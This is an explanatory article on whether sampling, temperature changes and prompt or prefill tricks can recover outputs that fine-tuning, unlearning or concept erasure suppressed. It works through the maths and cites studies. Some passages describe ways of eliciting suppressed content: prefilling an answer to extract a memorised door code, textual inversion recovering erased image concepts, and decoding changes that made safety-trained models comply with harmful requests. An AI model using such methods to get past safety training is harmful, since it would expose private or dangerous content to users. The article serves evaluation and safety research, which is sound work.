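# Can random sampling bring back behaviours that fine-tuning made improbable?

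## What it means for a behaviour to become improbable

Developers train large language models and image generators in stages. A long first stage, called pretraining, fits the model to an enormous body of text or images and leaves it able to produce nearly everything in that material, including things nobody wants from it. Shorter stages, called fine-tuning, then change what the model tends to produce, often to stop it from producing things such as weapon instructions, private addresses or images in a living painter's style. The unwanted output usually becomes rare, and an evaluator who tries some prompts and sees none of it may conclude that the model can no longer produce it.

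A *suppressed behaviour* is an output or skill that a model showed before fine-tuning and shows rarely or never afterwards. *Recovery* means getting the model to produce it more often than a model that never had it would by chance. Language and image models both use random numbers when they generate, so one simple way to attempt recovery is to draw many outputs or add more randomness than usual. How well this works depends on where the probabilities come from and how small they are.

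### From scores to text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$P(v) = \frac{e^{s(v)/T}}{\sum_u e^{s(u)/T}}$$

Here $s(v)$ is the score of token $v$, and $T$ is the temperature. At $T = 1$ the formula gives the model's own distribution. Higher values of $T$ flatten it and lower values sharpen it.

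Something still has to pick a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Temperature sampling draws at random from the formula above. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold, sets all others to zero, and draws from what remains. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, use a toy vocabulary of three tokens with scores 3, 2 and 0, and working through their example shows how much the choice matters:

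| Decoding | a (score 3) | b (score 2) | c (score 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.879 | 0.119 | 0.002 |
| T = 1 | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 |
| T = 2 | 0.547 | 0.331 | 0.122 |
| T = 1, top-p 0.9 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 |

Token c goes from about one draw in 460 at T = 0.5 to one in eight at T = 2, with the same model underneath. Under greedy decoding or top-p it never appears. (Top-p does not only remove junk: according to *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022), a threshold of 0.9 can cut a word with a probability of up to 0.1.)

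The model appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of each token's probability given everything before it (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). This product shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. An answer of 20 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about one in a million.

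Anyone with access to the model's token probabilities can multiply them to get the probability of one particular string. But a behaviour is rarely one string. A model can reveal an address in thousands of wordings, and the probability of the behaviour is the sum of the probabilities of all of them. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, point out that the number of possible answers soon exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, so in practice the only way to learn about the full distribution is to sample from it. They also observe that most evaluations don't sample. They use greedy decoding, which gives one answer per prompt by always picking the most probable token, so it can miss a token with a probability of 0.49 just as it misses one with a probability of one in a billion.

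### From noise to images

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from pure random noise and removing it in many small steps. At each step the network, guided by the text prompt, estimates how much of the current picture is noise, and the sampler subtracts part of it. If the sampler is deterministic, the same starting noise and prompt always give the same image. A stochastic sampler adds a little fresh noise at every step, so two runs from the same start give different images. In theory both kinds draw from the same distribution over images, provided that the stochastic sampler removes enough extra noise to make up for what it adds. The probability of a behaviour here is the chance that a random run produces an image with the object or style in question.

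### Training that suppresses

Four kinds of training matter most for what follows. The model as it was before the training is the *reference model*.

- **Supervised fine-tuning** shows the model example answers and raises the probability of each token in them. If the examples are refusals, the refusals take probability away from whatever the model would have written before.
- **Reinforcement learning from preferences** lets the model write answers, scores them with a second model fitted to human comparisons, and makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Lambert stresses that it works on whole responses and that, unlike supervised fine-tuning, it also tells the model which responses to avoid.
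- **Unlearning** aims to remove particular knowledge from a language model, often by pushing down the probability of the correct answers or by scrambling the internal signals that lead to them.
- **Concept erasure** does the same for an object or style in an image model, either by further training or by editing the weights that connect the prompt to the picture.

The word "unlearning" is contested. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) argues for reserving it for a strict guarantee that the resulting model is approximately indistinguishable from one retrained from scratch without the data in question. According to the paper, most of what is called unlearning in language models only lowers the likelihood of certain outputs and should be called something like "suppression". The retrained model is also useful as a *retrained control*, which shows how often a model gets the right answer by guessing,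 without having trained on that data.

### Three things that "gone" can mean

When a developer reports that a behaviour is gone, the report could be making any of these claims:

1. The behaviour is *rare on ordinary prompts*. People who use the model normally will hardly ever see it.
2. The behaviour is *out of reach of sampling*. Nobody could afford enough draws to find it.
3. The behaviour is *no longer encoded*. The weights do not contain what would produce it.

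A behaviour can be rare on ordinary prompts even though the information behind it is still in the model's weights. Suppose a company's model has read a document containing an eight-digit door code, and it answers correctly nine times in ten when someone asks for the code. The company trains it to refuse, but the training changes only how the answer begins. The opening of a refusal now has nearly all the probability, the opening "The code is" has one chance in 100,000, and everything after that opening works as before. The right code then comes up about once in 110,000 draws, so if a thousand users each ask once, there is a 99% chance that none of them gets it. But anyone who can start the model's answer with "The code is" will still get the right digits nine times in ten, whereas a model that never read the document would guess them once in 100 million attempts.

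Whether sampling can recover the code depends on how many answers someone can draw. A casual user won't draw the 110,000 short answers needed, but a laboratory easily could. If training had reduced the probability of the opening to one in $10^{15}$, the laboratory would fail too, even though the weights would still contain the code.

A model can also give the right answer with no trace of the secret left in it. If the secret were the answer to a yes-or-no question, such a model would still be right about half the time. Yoon and colleagues similarly argue that a properly retrained model may still give partly correct answers about the forgotten material, so on benchmarks that reward the lowest possible score, a zero can be a sign of blanket refusal.

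Image models can still encode a concept that they rarely produce from ordinary prompts. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. One of them, UCE, edits the weights that link text to image. After UCE, a classifier found the erased concept in 4.4% of images from ordinary prompts, but in 71.2% when the researchers used textual inversion to search for an input that would produce the concept.

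Such a search may supply the concept through the input rather than recover it from the model. Results for another method are evidence against this being the full explanation. When the concept had been erased by gradient ascent (training that directly lowers the concept's likelihood), the same search found it in only 0.6% of images. But the gradient-ascent model also did much worse on unrelated concepts, 52.2% against 75.0% for UCE, so some of its resistance to the search may come from general damage.

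*Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tests 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers by examining their internal features. It identifies features specific to the forgotten class, restores them in the middle layers, and checks whether the classifier recognises the class again. If it does, the study counts the class as suppressed rather than deleted. Such a recovery seems to bear most directly on the later layers, which can evidently still use the features once someone supplies them.

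*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) sorts unlearning methods for language models by whether they suppress a behaviour, weaken its internal representation, or achieve "true forgetting", meaning equivalence to a model retrained without the data. None of the families of methods it reviews reaches true forgetting. This scheme grades how deeply a method changes the model. Whether random sampling can bring a behaviour back is a separate question, because it depends on how many samples the searcher can draw as well as on the model.

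### Why the size of the probability matters

A softmax gives every token some probability, because the exponential of any finite score is positive. Every string therefore has some probability too, rounding in the computer's arithmetic aside. Ji and colleagues show the same thing another way. The softmax is the distribution that maximises expected score plus entropy, a bonus for spread, and the penalty for taking the last bit of probability from a token grows so steeply near zero that the optimum never gives any token zero probability. Calling a suppressed behaviour "still possible in principle" is therefore uninformative, since even a model that never saw the door code could produce it in principle.

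Fine-tuning changes the gaps between tokens' scores, which determine their relative probabilities. At temperature 1, each extra point in the gap between two tokens divides the lower-scoring token's relative probability by about 2.7. A gap of 12 points makes that token roughly 160,000 times less probable than the other, and a gap of 23 points makes it roughly ten billion times less probable.

If each draw shows the behaviour independently with probability $p$, it takes $1/p$ draws on average to see it once. Making $1/p$ draws gives about a 63% chance of seeing it at least once, and reaching 95% takes about $3/p$. Estimating $p$ with a typical error of 10% of its value takes many more draws, about $100/p$.

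According to *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), when the probability is well under $1/n$, a sample of $n$ almost always contains no hits, so it can't distinguish $10^{-10}$ from $10^{-20}$. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, treat probabilities from $10^{-5}$ down to $10^{-9}$ as out of reach of plain sampling. They decode greedily and draw the prompts at random, so their $p$ is a share of prompts, but the arithmetic is the same. At $10^{-5}$, their view looks pessimistic for someone who only wants to see a short answer once. At $10^{-9}$, an even chance or so of seeing it takes a billion draws, which is a lot for almost anyone.

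A behaviour too rare to show up in testing can still appear in deployment, because users collectively make far more draws. If a behaviour has $p = 10^{-7}$, a test of 1,000 answers will miss it 9,999 times out of 10,000, but a billion requests will produce it about 100 times. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from this gap in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, and forecast how the worst prompts will behave across up to 1,000 times as many queries as they tested. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) connect the gap to fine-tuning. They explain that undesirable outputs are often common in freshly trained models, and that later training makes those outputs rare but heavy use brings them out again.

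### Drawing from a distribution and changing it

Methods that use randomness to look for a suppressed behaviour do one of two quite different things.

Some sampling methods draw from the model's own distribution, such as asking a language model the same question a million times at temperature 1 with no truncation, or starting an image model from a million different noise patterns. Drawing more samples doesn't change the behaviour's probability $p$ on each draw. It only raises the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. The unmodified model produces the behaviour at rate $p$ anyway, so seeing it is direct evidence of what users will get under the same settings.

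Others change the distribution to try to make $p$ larger. They may raise the temperature, add noise to the weights, or give a diffusion sampler more noise than its schedule calls for, as Lu and colleagues do after each denoising step. This can increase $p$ a lot, but a hit then comes from a different system. If the temperature were so high that all tokens were equally likely, the door code would eventually turn up, but just as often in a model that never read the document. Hits under changed conditions therefore count as recovery only if a control model under the same change produces fewer. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), a study of networks that report which attributes an input has, sets a similar standard. It requires a recovered detector to respond to inputs that have the attribute and not to those that lack it, so increasing a suppressed output is not enough.

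Samples from a changed distribution can sometimes still be used to learn about the original. Dorman and colleagues tilt a small story-writing model towards unusual outputs, then weight each sample by how much more or less probable it was under the original model. With enough samples, the weighted average gives the original probability of those outputs. Checking a particular string of text is simpler, because anyone with the original model's weights can compute the probability it assigns to that string, however the string was found.

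Outside testers often don't have the weights, and they may not control the sampler either. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page lists a temperature setting from 0 to 2 but says that parameter support differs between models. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* say that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 return an error if a request sets temperature or top-p to a non-default value. Outside testers can still use randomness with those models by repeating the question, but they have to accept whatever $p$ the provider's settings give.

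## How the training objective sets how much probability is left

The loss function largely determines how improbable a suppressed behaviour becomes. One of its settings can determine whether a search for that behaviour by random sampling costs a few dollars or is too long for anyone to finish.

### Forward and reverse KL

Many training methods move a model's distribution towards some target distribution. KL divergence measures how far apart the two are. Write $\pi_*(y)$ for the probability of output $y$ under the target and $\pi(y)$ for its probability under the model. The forward KL is

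$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_* \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_*(y) \log \frac{\pi_*(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

and the reverse KL is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_*) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_*(y)}$$

Forward and reverse KL are both zero only when the model's distribution matches the target's. Forward KL averages over the target's outputs, so it becomes very large if the target often produces something that the model almost never does. Reverse KL averages over the model's outputs, so it rises steeply if the model produces things that have almost no probability under the target, but it barely increases if the model leaves out part of the target distribution.

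Suppose the target has two peaks: 49.9% full answers and 49.9% refusals, with the remaining 0.2% on garbled text that mixes the two. Neither of these models fits it well:

| Model | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99.8% refusals, 0.1% full answers, 0.1% garbled | 2.76 | 0.68 |
| One third each | 0.39 | 1.44 |

Forward KL favours the even spread, which keeps both peaks but also produces a lot of garbled text, while reverse KL favours the model that almost never gives full answers. Statisticians call a peak a mode, so forward KL is described as "mode-covering" and reverse KL as "mode-seeking". This contrast arises only when the model can't match the target exactly, because an exact match scores zero on both measures.

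Supervised fine-tuning minimises forward KL towards the distribution of the training examples, as Lambert shows: the usual loss equals that divergence plus a constant.

### The optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

In reinforcement learning the developer usually specifies a reward $R(y)$ rather than a target distribution. Training then tries to maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

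$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

A small β makes moving away cheap. This objective has a target hidden in it, which a short derivation brings out. Define

$$\pi_*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives $R(y) = \beta \log \pi_*(y) - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this for the reward, the terms in $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel and leave

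$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the model, and the second is at most zero, which it reaches when $\pi = \pi_*$. So under the best possible model, each output's probability is its reference probability multiplied by $e^{R/\beta}$ and divided by the constant $Z$. $Z$ cancels in the ratio of any two outputs' probabilities, so that ratio changes by a factor of $e^{\Delta R/\beta}$, where $\Delta R$ is the difference in reward.

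Suppose a behaviour has a reference probability of 0.1, the alternative has 0.9, and the behaviour's reward is lower by 1. The odds start at 1 to 9. With β = 0.1, the optimum multiplies them by $e^{-10}$, which leaves a probability of about 5 in a million, or one appearance in about 200,000 draws. Halving β to 0.05 squares this factor to $e^{-20}$, which leaves a probability of about 2 in ten billion, or one appearance in over 4 billion draws.

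Many developers use a much smaller β. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes 0.001 as common. At that value, if two outputs start equally probable and their rewards differ by only 0.1, the higher-reward output becomes about $10^{43}$ times more probable than the other.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that this optimum gives every action some probability if the reference model does, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. But as with the softmax, a probability above zero can still be too small to help a search. In the example above, β = 0.001 would leave the behaviour with a probability of about $10^{-435}$.

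In practice, errors in the reward probably matter more than β once β is small. A behaviour covers many outputs, and the suppression factor applies to each one separately. Suppose the reward model fails to detect the behaviour in some answers, perhaps because they are in an unusual format or another language, and gives them the same reward as the alternative. If those answers made up 1% of the behaviour's original probability, they keep their original odds against the alternative at every value of β, and the behaviour still appears about once in 900 draws.

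### Whether the direction of KL matters

Researchers disagree about why reinforcement learning makes outputs less varied, and some blame reverse KL. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, argue that GRPO, a popular algorithm that compares the scores of several answers to the same prompt, implicitly minimises reverse KL and so settles on the first good solution it finds. Their alternative sets a target distribution for each group of sampled answers, giving higher probability to answers with higher rewards, and trains the model towards it in a way that imitates forward KL. On combinatorial problems with many valid solutions but few good ones, this method raised a measure of solution quality from 40.1% to 43.9%. Li et al. (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, likewise argue that researchers' focus on reverse KL has led them to overlook other divergences that would preserve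 diversity.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make the same argument for image models in *TMPO*. They trained a toy diffusion model with several rewarded clusters. GRPO-style training ended on a single cluster even with a KL penalty, while a method that matches a reward-based target covered all of them.

These experiments don't isolate the effect of KL direction, because the new methods also change the target. According to *Beyond Mode Collapse*, the target of plain reward maximisation puts all its probability on the best answer. A model that matched this target would lose its variety under forward KL too. The new targets keep some probability on every reasonably good answer, and that alone could explain the results.

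GX-Chen and colleagues focus on what the target contains, because a flexible enough model can reach it by minimising either divergence. If two answers have equal rewards, their relative probability stays as it was in the reference model, whatever the value of β. If their rewards differ, β determines which is more probable. In one simulation, a common answer had reward 0.75 and a rarer one had reward 1.0. The formula predicts that the rarer answer becomes the more probable one when β falls below about 0.132, and in the simulation this happened between 0.15 and 0.10.

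Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that neither a KL penalty nor a Jensen–Shannon penalty, which treats both distributions alike, can stop the optimum from concentrating on one strategy once the reward gap divided by β passes a threshold. In their training runs, models with either penalty still collapsed.

On diversity among good answers, then, the case for reward scale and β looks stronger. But a suppressed behaviour is usually one that the reward marks down, and there the direction of the *penalty* can matter enormously. GX-Chen and colleagues also derive the optimum when the penalty is the forward divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$:

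$$\pi_*(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - R(y)}$$

where Λ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Applying both formulas to the earlier example gives:

| β | Behaviour's frequency, reverse-KL penalty | Behaviour's frequency, forward-KL penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 25 | 1 in 19 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 109 |
| 0.05 | 1 in 4.4 billion | 1 in 209 |
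| 0.001 | 1 in $10^{435}$ | 1 in 10,000 |

The forward-KL penalty grows without limit as the probability of a behaviour that the reference model showed a tenth of the time approaches zero, so the remaining probability shrinks roughly in proportion to β instead of exponentially. The same β doesn't constrain the model equally in both columns, and a reverse-KL penalty also leaves 1 in 109 if β is about 0.4. GX-Chen and colleagues mention that GRPO may have been estimating the forward KL by accident. If so, an implementation detail could determine whether a thousand draws are enough to find a penalised behaviour.

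### Why reinforcement learning may leave old behaviours alone

Lambert reviews experiments in which supervised fine-tuning caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning, although it would be expected to cause less if supervised fine-tuning is mode-covering and reinforcement learning is mode-seeking. In one, researchers trained models to navigate streets using absolute directions such as "north", then tested them with "left" and "right". Accuracy per step rose from 80.8% to 91.8% after reinforcement learning, but fell from 80.8% to 1.3% after supervised fine-tuning.

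Lambert's explanation is that a pretrained model's probability distribution already has many peaks. Supervised fine-tuning moves the model towards a fixed set of examples, even if they are far from anything it would write, and takes probability from the old peaks. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers, so it can shift one peak and leave the others alone. Another study in the book found that forgetting closely tracked the model's KL divergence from its starting point ($R^2 = 0.96$). Training on the model's own answers accounted for the whole difference between the two methods, and pushing probability away from bad answers had no discernible effect.

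This argument is about skills that the new training gives no incentive to change, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning only weakly suppresses behaviours it penalises. Combined with the optimum above, it suggests that reinforcement learning can make a behaviour extremely rare on the training prompts while leaving it nearly intact on very different ones. If that is right, varying the prompt should recover more than sampling more answers to the same prompt.

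### Whether training reaches its optimum

The frequencies in the table hold only if training finds the optimum, and there are several reasons to doubt that it does.

The KL penalty that developers implement may differ from the one in their stated objective. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examined four common ways of adding this penalty to language-model training. Only one gives the correct gradient on average. Another has an average gradient of zero, so in expectation it has no effect at any β. The version popularised by GRPO trains stably but doesn't optimise the stated objective. A published β is therefore weak evidence of how much less probable training made a behaviour. Lambert's *Lecture 10* says that developers of reasoning models often dropped the penalty. Without it, the optimal policy gives zero probability to any response that earns less than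 the highest reward.

Training without a penalty approaches that zero slowly, however. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive how the probabilities of two outcomes change under idealised training:

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the reward of outcome $i$ minus the current average reward. Each outcome's update scales with its own probability, so a common good answer gains probability faster than an equally good but rarer one. They use this to explain why models settle on a few solutions.

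The same equation implies that suppression slows as the behaviour becomes rarer. For a behaviour with probability $p$ and reward 0, against an alternative with reward 1, the log-odds fall at a rate of $2p(1-p)$. Once $p$ is small, it declines roughly as $1/(2t)$, where $t$ is training time. Reducing $p$ to one in a million therefore takes about a thousand times as much training as reducing it to one in a thousand. Supervised fine-tuning on refusals follows the same curve in this two-outcome setting. Suppression can be faster in real networks, because suppressing one wording also affects others and common optimisers enlarge small gradients, but the penalty still has less effect once a behaviour is rare.

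The number of answers sampled during training also limits how far the reward can lower a behaviour's probability. One training run described below used 450 steps of 128 prompts with 8 answers each, or about 460,000 answers. A behaviour with a probability of 5 in a million would turn up about twice. At 2 in ten billion it would almost certainly never turn up, and the reward can't penalise an answer that the model never gives. Probabilities that low would have to come from indirect effects of training on the network.

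Training can also go past its optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to output either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. Under the formula, the two answers should keep their original probability ratio. But all except one of the runs with an ordinary penalty ended up giving only one answer. Most settled on 1, which the original model preferred. Any that settled on 2 reversed the original order, which the optimum never does for equally rewarded answers. The snowballing that Sinha and colleagues describe is a more likely cause of this collapse than the target distribution.

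Finally, a network may be unable to represent the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this case for rewards that are either 0 or 1. When β is small, any gain in the share of valid answers outweighs closeness to the original model, so training moves towards models that are reliably right but give only a few different answers. The old mode-seeking intuition therefore applies to some extent here, because it concerns models that can't match the target.

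The formula describes well what the objective rewards, but it poorly predicts a suppressed behaviour's actual probability once the behaviour is too rare to be sampled in training. I read the evidence as suggesting that many penalised behaviours are well above their theoretical minimum probability.

### Losses that push a behaviour down directly

Many unlearning methods use no reward. The crudest is gradient ascent, which keeps lowering the log-probability of the answers to be forgotten. A log-probability has no lower bound, so neither does the loss, and the downward push never weakens. In the two-outcome setting above, the answer's probability falls exponentially with training time, and doubling the training time roughly squares the suppression factor.

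*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced a replacement, NPO, to avoid the general breakdown that gradient ascent causes when it runs for too long. NPO adapts a method for learning from pairs of better and worse answers by keeping only the worse ones. Let $r$ be the answer's current probability divided by its probability under the reference model. The loss for each answer is

$$\frac{2}{\beta} \log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)$$

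Differentiating it gives the same push as gradient ascent, multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. The multiplier starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes rarer. How quickly it shrinks depends on β, which here controls the shape of the loss rather than the weight of a penalty:

| Answer's probability relative to the reference | Gradient ascent | NPO, β = 0.1 | NPO, β = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
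| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 0.40 | 0.000008 |

*Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) uses β = 0.9 and notes that NPO turns into gradient ascent as β approaches zero. It is already fairly close to gradient ascent at β = 0.1. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) attributes NPO's stability to the loss having a lower bound. The loss reaches that bound only when the answer's probability is zero, so NPO keeps lowering the probability, but more and more slowly.

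After long gradient ascent, repeated sampling should almost never recover the original answer, and much of the output may be nonsense. After NPO with a large β, more of the original probability should remain. Because the ratio $r$ covers the whole answer, the push can fade while the individual tokens are still quite likely. If each token in a 20-token answer keeps 63% of its original probability, the probability of the whole answer falls to about a ten-thousandth of its original value.

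Both losses also act on specific strings, so other wordings of the same fact become rarer only as far as the training generalises. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) points out that NPO doesn't specify what the model should answer instead. Some of the freed probability could therefore go to a paraphrase of the fact the developer wanted to remove. Researchers can check this directly by drawing many answers from unlearned models.

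### How much fine-tuning narrows what a model can reach

The best-known evidence of narrowing comes from mathematics and programming, where nobody is trying to suppress anything. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. In one experiment they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

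| Training steps | Pass@1, test | Pass@256, test | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 42.5% | 64.3% |

The trained model is far better than its base model on a single attempt, but it solves fewer problems when given 256 attempts. Another trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 competition, while its base model solved those 19 and four more.

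Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 of these, and the trained model for 23. The pattern also holds for programming, where an answer must pass a set of tests and guessing rarely works.

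The optimum derived earlier can't produce this decline. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for the rest, it raises the total probability of a correct answer on every problem the model can solve at all, and pass@k depends only on that total. Yet pass@256 fell even on the training problems, so the target distribution alone can't explain the narrowing. Updates on one problem may have affected others, or rare solutions may never have come up during training and so never earned a reward. When Yue and colleagues added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 was much lower.

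The losses are also modest. Across six algorithms, pass@256 on the test problems ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, and three of the six were slightly above the base model's 69.1%. The main experiments sampled at temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.95, which gives the rarest tokens zero probability, so some solutions that seemed lost may still have had a small probability before that cutoff. Raising the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's helped a little but didn't close the gap.

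Yue and colleagues conclude that a model's reasoning stays within the limits of its base model. Later work disputes how general that is. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning with a curriculum can take a model beyond its base. But Li et al. treat falling pass@k as a frequent result of this kind of training, and Huang and colleagues report that late in training it becomes harder to elicit distinct ways of solving a problem, even by prompting for them. Reinforcement learning could well add new abilities while making some old solutions rarer, and only the second effect matters for recovery.

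Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, looked for the same loss within a single training run. They tested checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, and found that on average over 20% of the final model's errors were on problems that an earlier checkpoint had solved. This happened under both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In the paper's 2025 version, between 6.4% and 56.1% of all questions were solved at some point in training but answered wrongly at the end.

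Luck can inflate counts like these considerably. A model that always had a one-in-five chance of answering a question correctly could easily get it right at one of several checkpoints and wrong at the last, without having forgotten anything. In a second experiment, which controls for luck better, Li, Xu and colleagues spread a fixed number of attempts over the most recent checkpoints instead of taking them all from the final one, and pass@k rose by 4 to 19 points. Chance alone would not produce this gain, so the older checkpoints must have been better at some problems than the final model.

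However, the recovered solutions come from older weights, not from extra randomness in the final model, so someone who has only the final model can't use this method. If a developer suppressed a behaviour on purpose, anyone with a checkpoint from before the suppression wouldn't need to search for it by sampling.

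## What raising the temperature does to a suppressed behaviour

Someone who has only the fine-tuned model can often change its sampling settings, and temperature is the easiest to try. In 2023, researchers reported that changing the decoding settings could get some safety-trained chat models to comply with harmful requests.

For any two tokens $a$ and $b$, the softmax total cancels out of the ratio of their probabilities, which leaves

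$$\log \frac{P_T(a)}{P_T(b)} = \frac{s(a) - s(b)}{T} = \frac{1}{T} \log \frac{P_1(a)}{P_1(b)}$$

Temperature divides log-odds by $T$. A token with a logit 12 below that of the most likely token is about 160,000 times less probable than that token at T = 1, but only about 400 times less probable at T = 2. The rarer a token is, the larger the factor by which it gains on the most likely one. Raising the temperature therefore helps the tokens of a suppressed behaviour, but it also helps the tens of thousands of tokens that make no sense at a given point in the text. Many of those are rarer still, so they gain even more.

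### A worked example

Suppose that after fine-tuning, the first token of a suppressed answer has a probability of $10^{-6}$, each of 50,000 junk tokens has $10^{-9}$, and the first token of a refusal has the rest. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$, then divides the results by their sum.

At T = 1.5, the suppressed opening has a weight of $10^{-4}$ and each junk token has a weight of $10^{-6}$. The junk weights add up to 0.05 and the refusal keeps a weight of about 1, so the total is 1.05. The opening's probability is about $9.5 \times 10^{-5}$, a 95-fold gain, while junk tokens make up 4.8% of draws. At T = 2, the opening's probability rises to about $3.9 \times 10^{-4}$, but junk tokens make up 61% of draws.

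An answer also needs the tokens after the opening. Suppose 50 more must follow, each step offers one good token and the same 50,000 junk tokens, and a single junk token ruins the answer:

| T | Suppressed opening | Junk per draw | All 50 later tokens clean | Whole behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 1 million | 0.005% | 99.8% | 1 in 1 million |
| 1.2 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.16% | 92% | 1 in 110,000 |
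| 1.37 | 1 in 24,000 | 1.3% | 51% | 1 in 47,000 |
| 1.5 | 1 in 10,500 | 4.8% | 8.7% | 1 in 120,000 |
| 1.7 | 1 in 4,200 | 20% | 0.001% | 1 in 350 million |
| 2 | 1 in 2,600 | 61% | practically never | 1 in $10^{24}$ |

The behaviour's probability rises from about $10^{-6}$ at T = 1 to a peak of 21 times that near T = 1.37, then falls to $8 \times 10^{-6}$ at T = 1.5. By T = 1.7 the behaviour is about 350 times rarer than at T = 1, and at T = 2 its probability is practically zero.

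Longer answers have a lower best temperature and gain less from it. With the same numbers, a one-token answer is most frequent near T = 2.05, where it becomes about 390 times more frequent. If 500 tokens must follow the opening, the best temperature is about 1.19 and the gain is roughly fivefold. Deeper suppression makes the gain larger, but not necessarily useful. An opening that starts at $10^{-15}$, with 50 tokens to follow, becomes almost 10,000 times more frequent at the best temperature, but seeing it once still takes about 100 billion draws.

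Real distributions are more complicated than this example. It is too pessimistic if a reader can overlook one odd token, but too optimistic if that token disrupts the model's later predictions.

Someone who controls the sampler can avoid most of the damage by raising the temperature for the first token only. In the example, using T = 2 for that token and T = 1 afterwards produces the whole behaviour once in 2,600 draws. This works if the suppression is concentrated in the opening, as it was with the door code.

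### The peak in real models

Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, analyse the same trade-off in terms of precision, the share of a model's output that is plausible, and recall, the share of plausible text that the model covers. Grammar and meaning rule out most tokens at most positions, but a softmax gives every token some probability. In a simplified case with both features, Verine and colleagues show that recall falls once the temperature passes some threshold. They say that recall commonly rises, peaks, and then settles below its level at T = 1.

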